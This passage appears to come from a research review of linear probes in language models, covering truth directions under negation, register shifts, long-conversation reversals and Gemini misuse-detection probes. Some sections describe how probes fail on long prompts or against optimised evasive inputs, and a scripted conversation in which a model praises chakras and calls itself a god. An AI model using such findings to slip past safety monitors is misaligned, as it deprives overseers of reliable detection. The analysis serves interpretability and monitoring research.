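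Here μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The *general truth direction* $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The *polarity-sensitive direction* $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but negation reverses it, so true negated statements lie at the same end as false affirmative ones.

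Suppose that the two directions are perpendicular, that $t_G$ has length 2 and $t_P$ has length 3, and that we have subtracted μ. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will point from (−2, −3) to (2, 3):

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 3) | Score along $t_G$ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (2, 3) | 13 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−2, −3) | −13 | −2 |
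| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (2, −3) | −5 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−2, 3) | 5 | −2 |

The affirmative probe mixes the two directions, and in general it gives a true negated statement the score

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

This holds for any angle between the two directions. Whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The readout of Jang and colleagues failed in the same way on negated questions and reversed answer labels.

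A two-dimensional subspace is therefore more robust than one dimension fitted to affirmative statements, because it keeps the information needed for both affirmative and negated statements. But the single direction in the last column of the table makes no mistakes. The second dimension is mainly useful for finding this direction, which requires training data that contain negations. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, subtracting the average false activation from the average true one cancels the $t_P$ terms and leaves $2t_G$.

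The accuracies that Bürger and colleagues report fit this reading. They compared ordinary logistic regression on the full activation with a classifier that uses only $t_G$ and a direction separating affirmative from negated statements, which lets the cut-off differ between the two:

| Test data | Two directions | Full activation |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
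| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% |

Both classifiers had seen negations in training, and on new topics the one using the full activation did just as well as the restricted one. The restricted classifier was better only when the test statements were less like the training ones. On the role-play test, which had 104 replies, its accuracy also varied less between training samples (a standard deviation of 2 points, against 8), as one would expect from a probe with fewer weights to fit. But it also multiplies the coordinate along $t_G$ by the square root of the number of tokens, to correct for weaker signals in longer statements. We can't say how much of the 16-point gap comes from the choice of subspace without a version of logistic regression that makes the same correction, or a test on random directions.

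Truth also takes up more than two dimensions. Bürger and colleagues averaged the true and the false activations within each set of statements and applied PCA to the averages. For affirmative statements, the first PC held about 60% of the variance. It would have held about 17% if the six topics had equally large but unrelated truth directions, so the topics clearly share a direction. When negated statements were added, the first two PCs together held a little over 60%, and their cosine similarities with $t_G$ and $t_P$ were 0.87 and 0.93.

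Nearly 40% of the variance lies outside these two directions, and some of it is useful within a topic. After both directions were projected out, a probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. A new direction fitted to the remaining activations of affirmative and negated statements did not transfer, but adding statements joined by "and" to the training data restored transfer to both kinds of compound statement. The two directions generalise best across these topics, but smaller ones also exist.

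*Social Priors* (2026) later used the same method in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and fitted $t_G$ on only four sets of 354 statements (cities, Spanish translations and their negations). The direction had an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative and within negated statements. Without refitting, it also had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models, and fine-tuning did not make it worse. But the median detection rate was 50% at a false-positive rate of 1%, another case where a high AUROC accompanies weak detection at a strict threshold.

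### The layer and the model

Bürger and colleagues picked layer 12 because true and false statements separated best there within individual datasets. Both directions contribute to that separation, so this criterion can select a layer where $t_P$ is still strong.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* covers all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on new ones. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated versions was close to zero, meaning that for almost every pair of a true and a false statement, they ranked the false one as more likely to be true. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way transferred well to the negated statements.

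The formula for the affirmative probe's score accounts for this sequence. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%, so the score of a true negated statement should be negative. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, so the score should be near zero. This matches Bürger and colleagues' finding that true and false negated statements didn't separate at all along the affirmative direction at that layer. In later layers, $t_P$ weakens and $t_G$ dominates, so the score becomes positive.

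The paper takes this to mean that the two-dimensional subspace is a temporary stage in the model's processing, not a universal property. That seems right for $t_P$, but a plane that contains $t_G$ still works after $t_P$ has faded. A bigger practical problem is that the probes' directions change sharply in the middle layers, so a direction fitted in an early layer can't simply be reused in a late one.

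Depth alone doesn't explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann found it in the last few layers of LLaMA-30B, well past the point where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had recovered. Their networks were non-linear, and LLaMA-30B is an older model without chat training. Either difference could matter.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that whether a probe transfers depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, for each of six topics. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its chat version. The probes also depended on something the model had learned. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, probes trained and tested on statements about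 animals had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

The study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar. It also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, about where the two directions are equally strong. Small differences between topics could therefore decide which side of 0.5 a probe falls on, and a later layer might have given six successes out of six. The trend across models is suggestive, but it could partly reflect how early each model separates truth from polarity.

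A model's activations can also represent whether a negated statement is true even when the model answers wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared linear probes with models' own answers about whether negated statements were true, before and after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect it. Post-training corrected those answers.

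### Statements that take several steps to check

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes negated facts, which add one operation to a fact the model has already learned, and statements that require counting or arithmetic, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes trained on simple facts transferred well to negated facts and to pairs of facts joined by "and" at layer 25, but did much worse on counting.

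More complex training data didn't help. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so some of the information was available, but along a different direction. The directions may differ because the model can check a list of two by looking up two facts, without counting anything. Once the lists had three cities, probes began to perform poorly even on the kind of statement they were trained on.

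Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. Probes trained on sums transferred better to simple factual statements, such as those about cities, than to sums with an extra step or two. Probes trained on two-step sums had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step sums, while probes trained on one-step sums like "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on the three kinds of simple factual statement, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness.

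Two things limit what we can conclude. Harder statements in these datasets are also longer, and Bürger and colleagues found that the signal along $t_G$ weakens with length. The experiments also didn't record whether the model could answer correctly. If it can't solve a three-step sum, there may be no judgment for a truth direction to represent.

### The dispute over superficial changes

More generally, truth directions may work only on text that resembles the model's training data. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on four sets of true and false statements or answers. They added typos and punctuation noise, negated the statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda, and translated the text into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each text was to the model.

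On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B's probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and scores fell as perplexity rose. Scores followed the same pattern on the other datasets and in nearly all the models, and they fell about as fast on questions that the model answered correctly. Translation lowered scores more than the other changes did, even though it didn't make the text measurably harder to predict.

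The size of the effect is harder to judge. Haller and colleagues summarise it as a standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity, which ranges from −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. A slope standardised within one set of results can't go below −1, so the scaling was probably shared across several sets. For the same probe and model on the question set MMLU, the slope is −1.76 in one comparison and −0.53 in another. The slopes may be enough to rank models within a comparison, but they don't show how many points of AUROC a model lost.

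Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They took 500 American medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset and paired each with one right and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On the 100 held-out questions, the probes' AUROC was on average 0.095 lower in the other three registers than in textbook prose.

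Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on one register and applied it to another, whereas Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the text and tested it on text altered in the same way. The second set of results therefore shows whether any direction works on the altered text, but not whether the original one still does. This also explains why negation did not harm the performance of Haller and colleagues' non-linear probe, which had been trained on negated statements.

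The medical study has enough data to make both comparisons on the same held-out questions:

| Register | Average perplexity | AUROC, probe trained on textbook prose | AUROC, probe trained on this register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Slang | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical shorthand | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

On clinical shorthand, the textbook probe lost 0.149. A probe trained on shorthand still lost 0.096, so about two thirds of the loss remains even with the right training data, as Haller and colleagues would predict. On patient language, a new probe recovered the entire loss, so the only problem was that the textbook direction was slightly wrong. The textbook probe also lost more on registers with higher perplexity, but four registers are too few to establish a trend.

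The two studies' findings are compatible, and their authors mostly disagree about how far a probe's score can drop before it stops counting as robust. Since guessing gives 0.5, the average drop of 0.095 is about a third of the textbook probe's advantage over chance, and the drop on shorthand is about half. Mishra and colleagues also used the test questions to choose the best layer for each register. When they chose the layer using textbook items alone, as someone without examples of the other registers would have to, the average drop grew to 0.160.

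### Specialties, exams and negation in medicine

Probes trained on seven medical specialties lost an average of 0.031 AUROC when tested on eight others. The losses were much larger when the exam changed. The textbook probe lost 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, where its AUROC was only 0.56. Rewriting the MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the losses come from differences in how the exams' wrong answers were written.

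Part of the drop may simply reflect answer length. When Claude rewrote the MedQA items, it tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten items, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA. A probe trained on the rewritten items could have learned to use this cue, which disappeared when the exam changed.

To check that the probe wasn't relying on length alone, Mishra and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe on the original MedQA answers, where word count is almost useless. It had an AUROC of 0.653. Compared with that baseline, the score of 0.56 on MedMCQA is a drop of about 0.09, no larger than the loss from a change of register, and the score of about 0.65 on MMLU is no drop. The baseline isn't exact, because it comes from a different probe. But the original textbook probe reached 0.727 when Claude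 also rewrote the MedMCQA answers, which also suggests that changing the exam has a smaller effect than the original scores imply. Anyone who uses the textbook probe on a different exam will still get worse results, but much of the drop may come from how the training data were made.

The medical evidence on negation is weak. Mishra and colleagues sorted by hand the most confident errors for one model, Llama-3-8B. In 7 of the 32 cases they tallied, the probe had rejected a correct answer that contained a negation, such as a statement that a drug was *not* the likely cause of a symptom. They didn't count the negated answers that the probe got right, so the error rate on negations is unknown. The controlled experiments on simple facts are much better evidence that negation can reverse a probe's output.

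Training on all four registers raised the probe's AUROC on the three non-textbook registers by an average of 0.061 and lowered it on textbook prose by at most about 0.03. It is less clear that this would fix the cut-off. For the Llama-3-8B probe trained on textbook prose, the score that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patient language, 1.00 on clinical shorthand and 0.04 on slang. A cut-off chosen for patient language would therefore reject many correct answers written in slang, even though the probe still ranks right answers above wrong ones about 70% of the time.

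## When does a subspace stop carrying the information it carried before?

A subspace can stop being useful because the context has changed what its directions encode, because the information has moved within the activation, because the subspace never tracked the property in the first place, or because further training has changed the model. All four look the same to someone who only sees a probe's score fall. Fitting new probes to the new data helps to tell them apart:

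| Old probe | New probe in the same subspace | New probe on the full activation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | The information is still in the subspace, but along another direction or with the opposite sign |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The information has left the subspace |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or no linear probe can read it |

Few studies run the test in the middle column. They can show that information survived, but not whether it stayed in the subspace.

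### A conversation can reverse a direction

Truth probes can fail on negated statements, and a long conversation can reverse a truth direction even when the wording of the question stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this reversal mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They gave the model yes/no questions, each paired with both answers, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations for questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to find a direction from non-factual to factual answers.

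In a preliminary test, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The direction that had ranked factual answers above non-factual ones now ranked them the other way round. It may have represented only the answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers fitted a new direction on data that included opposite-day prompts. The new direction worked both with and without those prompts.

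They then replayed two conversations from prewritten scripts. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points, they asked questions and computed

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where φ is the probe's score and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $q_i$. A shift that raises every score equally cancels out, so a negative margin means that the probe favours the non-factual answers overall.

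For basic facts, the margin stayed about the same throughout. For questions on the topic of the conversation, it became negative in both cases. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
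| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

This resembles the translated reviews in the toy network, except that only one topic is affected. The direction hasn't changed, but the activations for some answers have moved to the other side. Testing the probe on basic facts during the conversation would not have revealed the problem.

The direction seems to encode what the current speaker would treat as true. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. An extra turn in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras moved the margin most of the way back, though not above zero. Adding opposite-day prompts to the training data had ruled out one way for a model's answers to depart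 from the facts, but it had not ruled out role-playing.

The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion one showed little change. Directions found without labels were less robust. Lampinen and colleagues ran contrast-consistent search 100 times to find directions that give consistent answers to yes/no questions. They kept the 70 that were at least 90% accurate on basic facts with no context. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on basic facts.

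The study covers few conversations. It also doesn't report fitting a new probe to on-topic questions after the conversation, so we can't tell whether the factual answer was still readable along another direction.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be Yes. With no context, pushing the activation along this direction made the model answer Yes more often. The same push made it answer No more often after the chakras conversation, but still made it answer Yes more often after the consciousness conversation. Testing only the consciousness conversation would therefore have suggested that steering still works after long contexts.

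### Probes that fail although the information survives

In the conversation study, one direction kept working on some questions but reversed on others. Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct can fail across a whole dataset. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 such probes on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data.

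Their score measures how well a probe picks out bad answers. They discard the answers the probe trusts least, a few at a time, and track the average quality of the rest. If A is the area under the resulting curve, the prediction-rejection ratio is

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than discarding answers at random. The table shows Llama's results for a small neural network that reads the middle-layer activation, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Every probe had 1,800 training examples.

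| Training data | Short answers (about 2 words) | Long answers (about 38 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (probability the model gave its answer) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the model's own probability beat the probe when the probe's training data came from elsewhere. On long answers, nothing transferred well. In a smaller set of tests, quadrupling the training data raised the score only from 0.36 to 0.40 when the data came from other datasets, and from 0.30 to 0.32 when it came from a different task.

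To see what had gone wrong, Stacey and colleagues projected Llama's activations onto a plane. They chose its two directions by partial least squares, which looks for directions that covary with the quality of the answers in the training data. They then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality on the test data:

| Test dataset | Plane fitted on the same dataset | On nine other datasets | On a different task |
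|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (short) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA (short) | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA (long) | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Every plane has two dimensions, so having few dimensions can't explain the drop. Linear probes still worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, so the information was still there, but its relationship to the activations had changed. The researchers didn't fit new probes inside the old planes, so it isn't clear whether the information had left those planes or only changed direction within them.

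Part of the failure on long answers comes from the labels, which were based on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference. When Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade the PubMedQA answers in both training and testing, the probe scored 0.69 on the same dataset, 0.31 with other datasets and 0.46 with a different task. Transfer still lowered the score a lot, but the probe stayed well above chance. A probe trained on GPT-5's grades and tested against AlignScore got −0.08 even without a shift, so the two measures must differ on which long answers are good. For example, answers that were only a yes or no got low AlignScores, and a probe could learn to spot those in PubMedQA without learning anything useful elsewhere.

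They also tested linear probes on middle-layer activations, including one restricted to principal components. The scores are averages over both models and three datasets:

| Linear probe | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact least squares, all dimensions | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| The same with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Exact least squares on principal components | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
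| Gradient descent, all dimensions | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

PCA improved the least-squares probe on every kind of data, but a probe that used all the dimensions and a different training procedure did even better. PCA therefore probably helped here mostly by reducing overfitting. PCA was not compared with random directions.

### Long prompts

A probe can also fail because of how it combines tokens, even if the direction it reads still works. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but in one test the researchers hid harmful requests among whole code repositories, in prompts that could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

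Their simplest probe scores every token along a direction w and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Other versions combined the token scores differently:

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
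| Attention-weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes get their direction from the same training procedure, which averages over tokens. They differ only on new prompts, where one averages the token scores and the other uses their peak. Since the second detects nearly all the long attacks, the direction must still respond to them, and averaging must hide that response in the first. For example, suppose each token of a harmful request scores +4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 200-token request averages +4 by itself, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages −0.999, almost the same as code alone.

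Looking for a peak creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The ten-token window reduces this risk because a single odd token counts for less.

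Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, but training took 22 times the resources. None of their methods did much to stop people who optimise inputs to evade the probe.

Stacey and colleagues' probes transferred better when they used an average over the whole answer than when they used only its last token. Averaging presumably helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens and fails when a few tokens contain all of it.

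### Directions whose meaning depends on the dataset

Sometimes a direction fails on new data because researchers misunderstood it from the start. Researchers often interpret a direction by reading the inputs that score highest along it, as in the deception study that chose principal components by their descriptions. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this method can mislead.

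Researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora all asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and began with a date. Those from novels were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets.

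They also included a random-direction control. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 80% |
| Top of a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

A random direction therefore looks just as meaningful as a neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the activations are arranged. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset are far from those furthest along the same direction in another.

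Some directions keep part of their meaning from one dataset to another. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as each neuron's activation increased. Such a trend appeared in 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 5.9% of pairs showed the same trend in both. We would expect about 3.1% if trends in the two datasets were unrelated. There is therefore some agreement, but most trends in one dataset don't appear in the other.

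### Swaps that work through dormant pathways

Testing a direction by intervening on it, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does with its swaps, can mislead us even though it seems safer than reading examples. We have already seen that a direction can control the model's answer without predicting errors. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such control doesn't even guarantee that the model normally uses the direction.

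Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and outputs x again:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, even though it varies with the input. $h_2$ is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is always zero. Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out $h_3$ altogether, and swap its contents from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

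$$(1,0,1) + vv^\top\big[(5,0,5) - (1,0,1)\big] = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1)$$

The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if v carried the signal. In fact, the difference in $h_1$ spread into $h_2$ and activated it.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed something to", where the right answer is Mary, the name that isn't repeated. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the residual stream and one inside a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

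| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| One learned direction | 47% | 141% |

In the feed-forward layer, swapping one direction had a far larger effect than swapping all the hidden values. This layer has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the rest of the model. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, the direction's effect fell from 47% to 14%. In a similar test in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 141% to 128%.

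Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and see these results as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They mainly argue that the test also rules out directions that everyone accepts. In the toy network, they split the direction of $h_3$ into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Swapping along the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

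That calculation leaves the second part at its original length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length one, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the output is 5. The same is true for the supposedly illusory direction v, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6, which is better than $h_3$. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the toy network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

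Wu and colleagues also point out that the feed-forward swap changed the model's chosen name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to this choice, so one part can matter without changing the result. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the learned direction switched the name about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. Both groups therefore accept the residual-stream direction but disagree about what to call the feed-forward one.

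The component that the model doesn't use is the main concern for stability. If it stopped tracking the order of the names on new inputs, the model's answers wouldn't change, so someone relying on that direction couldn't detect the failure from the model's behaviour. Neither paper tests whether this happens.

### How a few huge coordinates can take over PCA

Top principal components can also be less meaningful than they look, because massive activations can put most of the variance on the first one. The arithmetic is simple. If a fraction p of tokens has the value M on some coordinate and the rest have values near zero, the variance along that coordinate is

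$$p(1-p)M^2$$

Suppose only the first token of each 500-token text has a massive activation, with M = 1,000 in one coordinate, and the other 4,095 coordinates have a variance of 0.1 each. The massive coordinate then has a variance of about 1,996 and the others total about 410, so a single direction has 83% of the variance. With texts of 50 tokens, the share rises to 98%.

The first PC in this example only distinguishes first tokens from later ones. Its value at the last token of a prompt is always near zero, so it is useless to a probe that reads that token. Keeping a fixed number of components, say 16, wastes one of them. Keeping enough components to reach 95% of the variance is much worse, because with the shorter texts that rule keeps only this direction. This may be why the language probes restricted to 98% of the variance failed in several models.

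It also makes the subspace depend on how someone collects the activations. Leaving out first tokens would remove the direction, and the new first PC would be perpendicular to the old one even though the model and the texts were the same. In Qwen-2.5-7B, dropping the first token wasn't enough. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA stops any one coordinate from dominating, but it also inflates coordinates that barely vary and may contain mostly noise.

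### What happens when the model changes

Developers often keep training a model after someone has fitted a probe to it. The most direct way to test whether the probe's direction still works is to apply it to the new model. In such a test, the truth direction from Qwen3-32B performed no worse after fine-tuning. Other studies mostly measure how far directions or activations have moved.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. In each model, he used 400 prompts to fit a direction that separates maths problems from trivia questions. Both directions had an AUROC of 1.00, but the cosine between them averaged only 0.45, an angle of about 63°.

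An angle of that size doesn't necessarily ruin the old probe. When each direction is the difference between two class averages, a cosine of 0.45 means that 45% of the new gap between the classes still lies along the old direction. If the new gap is six standard deviations wide and the spread is the same in both directions, the gap along the old direction is 2.7 standard deviations, and the AUROC falls only from nearly 1.00 to 0.97. The task was also very easy, since a classifier that used only which words appeared had an AUROC of 0.99. A new probe could therefore have succeeded even if the model had preserved nothing subtle. Nabi tested one small model and used a checkpoint he didn't train himself, so this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

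Supervised fine-tuning seems to move activations less. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96 on four tasks. But when the same activations were converted into sparse-autoencoder features, the similarity was as low as 0.557.

The cosine of 0.96 may be less reassuring than it sounds, because two activations of equal length with that cosine are 0.28 lengths apart. Activations for unrelated prompts in Llama's final layer were only 0.59 lengths apart. If unrelated prompts were that close here, fine-tuning could have moved activations almost half as far as a complete change of prompt. Sparse features are also more sensitive because each one is zero below a threshold, so a small movement can switch it on or off.

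*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of a model's behaviour from slow drift in its representations. One of its tests uses artificial sequences generated by a grammar. The model is fine-tuned on data that leave out some of the grammar's rules. A linear probe, fitted only on sequences that follow the remaining rules, then has to recognise symbols produced by the missing ones. If the probe succeeds, the model still represents something absent from its fine-tuning data.

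Probes can also transfer between models with different fine-tuning. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes to identify which of five hidden concepts a model had learned during fine-tuning. Probes trained under one combination of fine-tuning procedure and prompt worked under many others. But all of these models had been fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on the original model would have worked on them.

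If some subspace held a model's safety training and little else, developers could protect it while they trained the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for one in five Llama and Qwen models. They worked mostly with the weights, not the activations. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the leading directions of the difference. If W is the weight change from later fine-tuning and the columns of U are k of these directions, they could keep either part of the change:

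$$UU^\top W \qquad \text{or} \qquad W - UU^\top W$$

The leading directions contained no larger a share of harmful fine-tuning than of useful fine-tuning on maths problems. Keeping only the part inside them made both kinds of training more effective than keeping an equally large random part, though sometimes only slightly. When the fine-tuning data mixed maths with 20% harmful examples, removing the leading directions made the model less harmful but also worse at maths. It reduced maths ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. These directions seem to matter for learning in general, so freezing them to protect safety would also hinder useful learning.

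Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping subspaces. This is consistent with the success of probes that detect malicious requests. In the toy network, favourable and hostile reviews both vary along the subject axis, so PCA on either group alone gives the same direction, but a probe along the sentiment axis separates the two groups perfectly.

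## How can a stable subspace be found without data from the new distribution?

If nobody knows how future inputs will differ, a stable subspace can only be inferred from variation in the data already collected. One approach pairs inputs that a classifier should treat alike and removes the directions along which they differ. Another compares several sources of data and keeps the directions that vary in all of them. Both have outperformed simpler baselines, but mainly when the changes were like those in the collected data. Some of the best results also used shifted examples to choose the settings.

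### Removing the directions that differ within pairs

GRIT, the method of Bai and colleagues, starts from pairs such as the same bird pasted onto a land background and a water background. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, the method computes

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \delta_i^\top$$

and removes the r eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues from every activation. It then trains a classifier on what is left. Unlike the fixed readout of Jang and colleagues, this classifier can adapt to the loss of the removed directions, but it can also learn to use any traces of the nuisance that remain.

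The method assumes that there is a subspace S for which any two inputs with the same projection onto S have the same chance of being positive, even if they come from different populations. The distribution of projections onto S may differ between populations, and so may the relationship between the rest of the activation and the labels. A subspace can satisfy this assumption without being useful. For example, the subspace containing only the zero vector satisfies it when the classes are equally common in every population.

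Real pairs also differ in accidental ways. If this noise has variance σ² in every direction, it adds σ² to every eigenvalue of the expected C and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Only its random fluctuations tilt the estimated subspace. With more pairs than dimensions, the resulting increase in the bound on the classifier's error is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{g}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{g}\right)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

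where g is the variance of the true differences along the nuisance direction that the pairs cover least. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves this term. For the same noise and coverage, an activation with 4,096 dimensions needs eight times as many pairs as one with 512.

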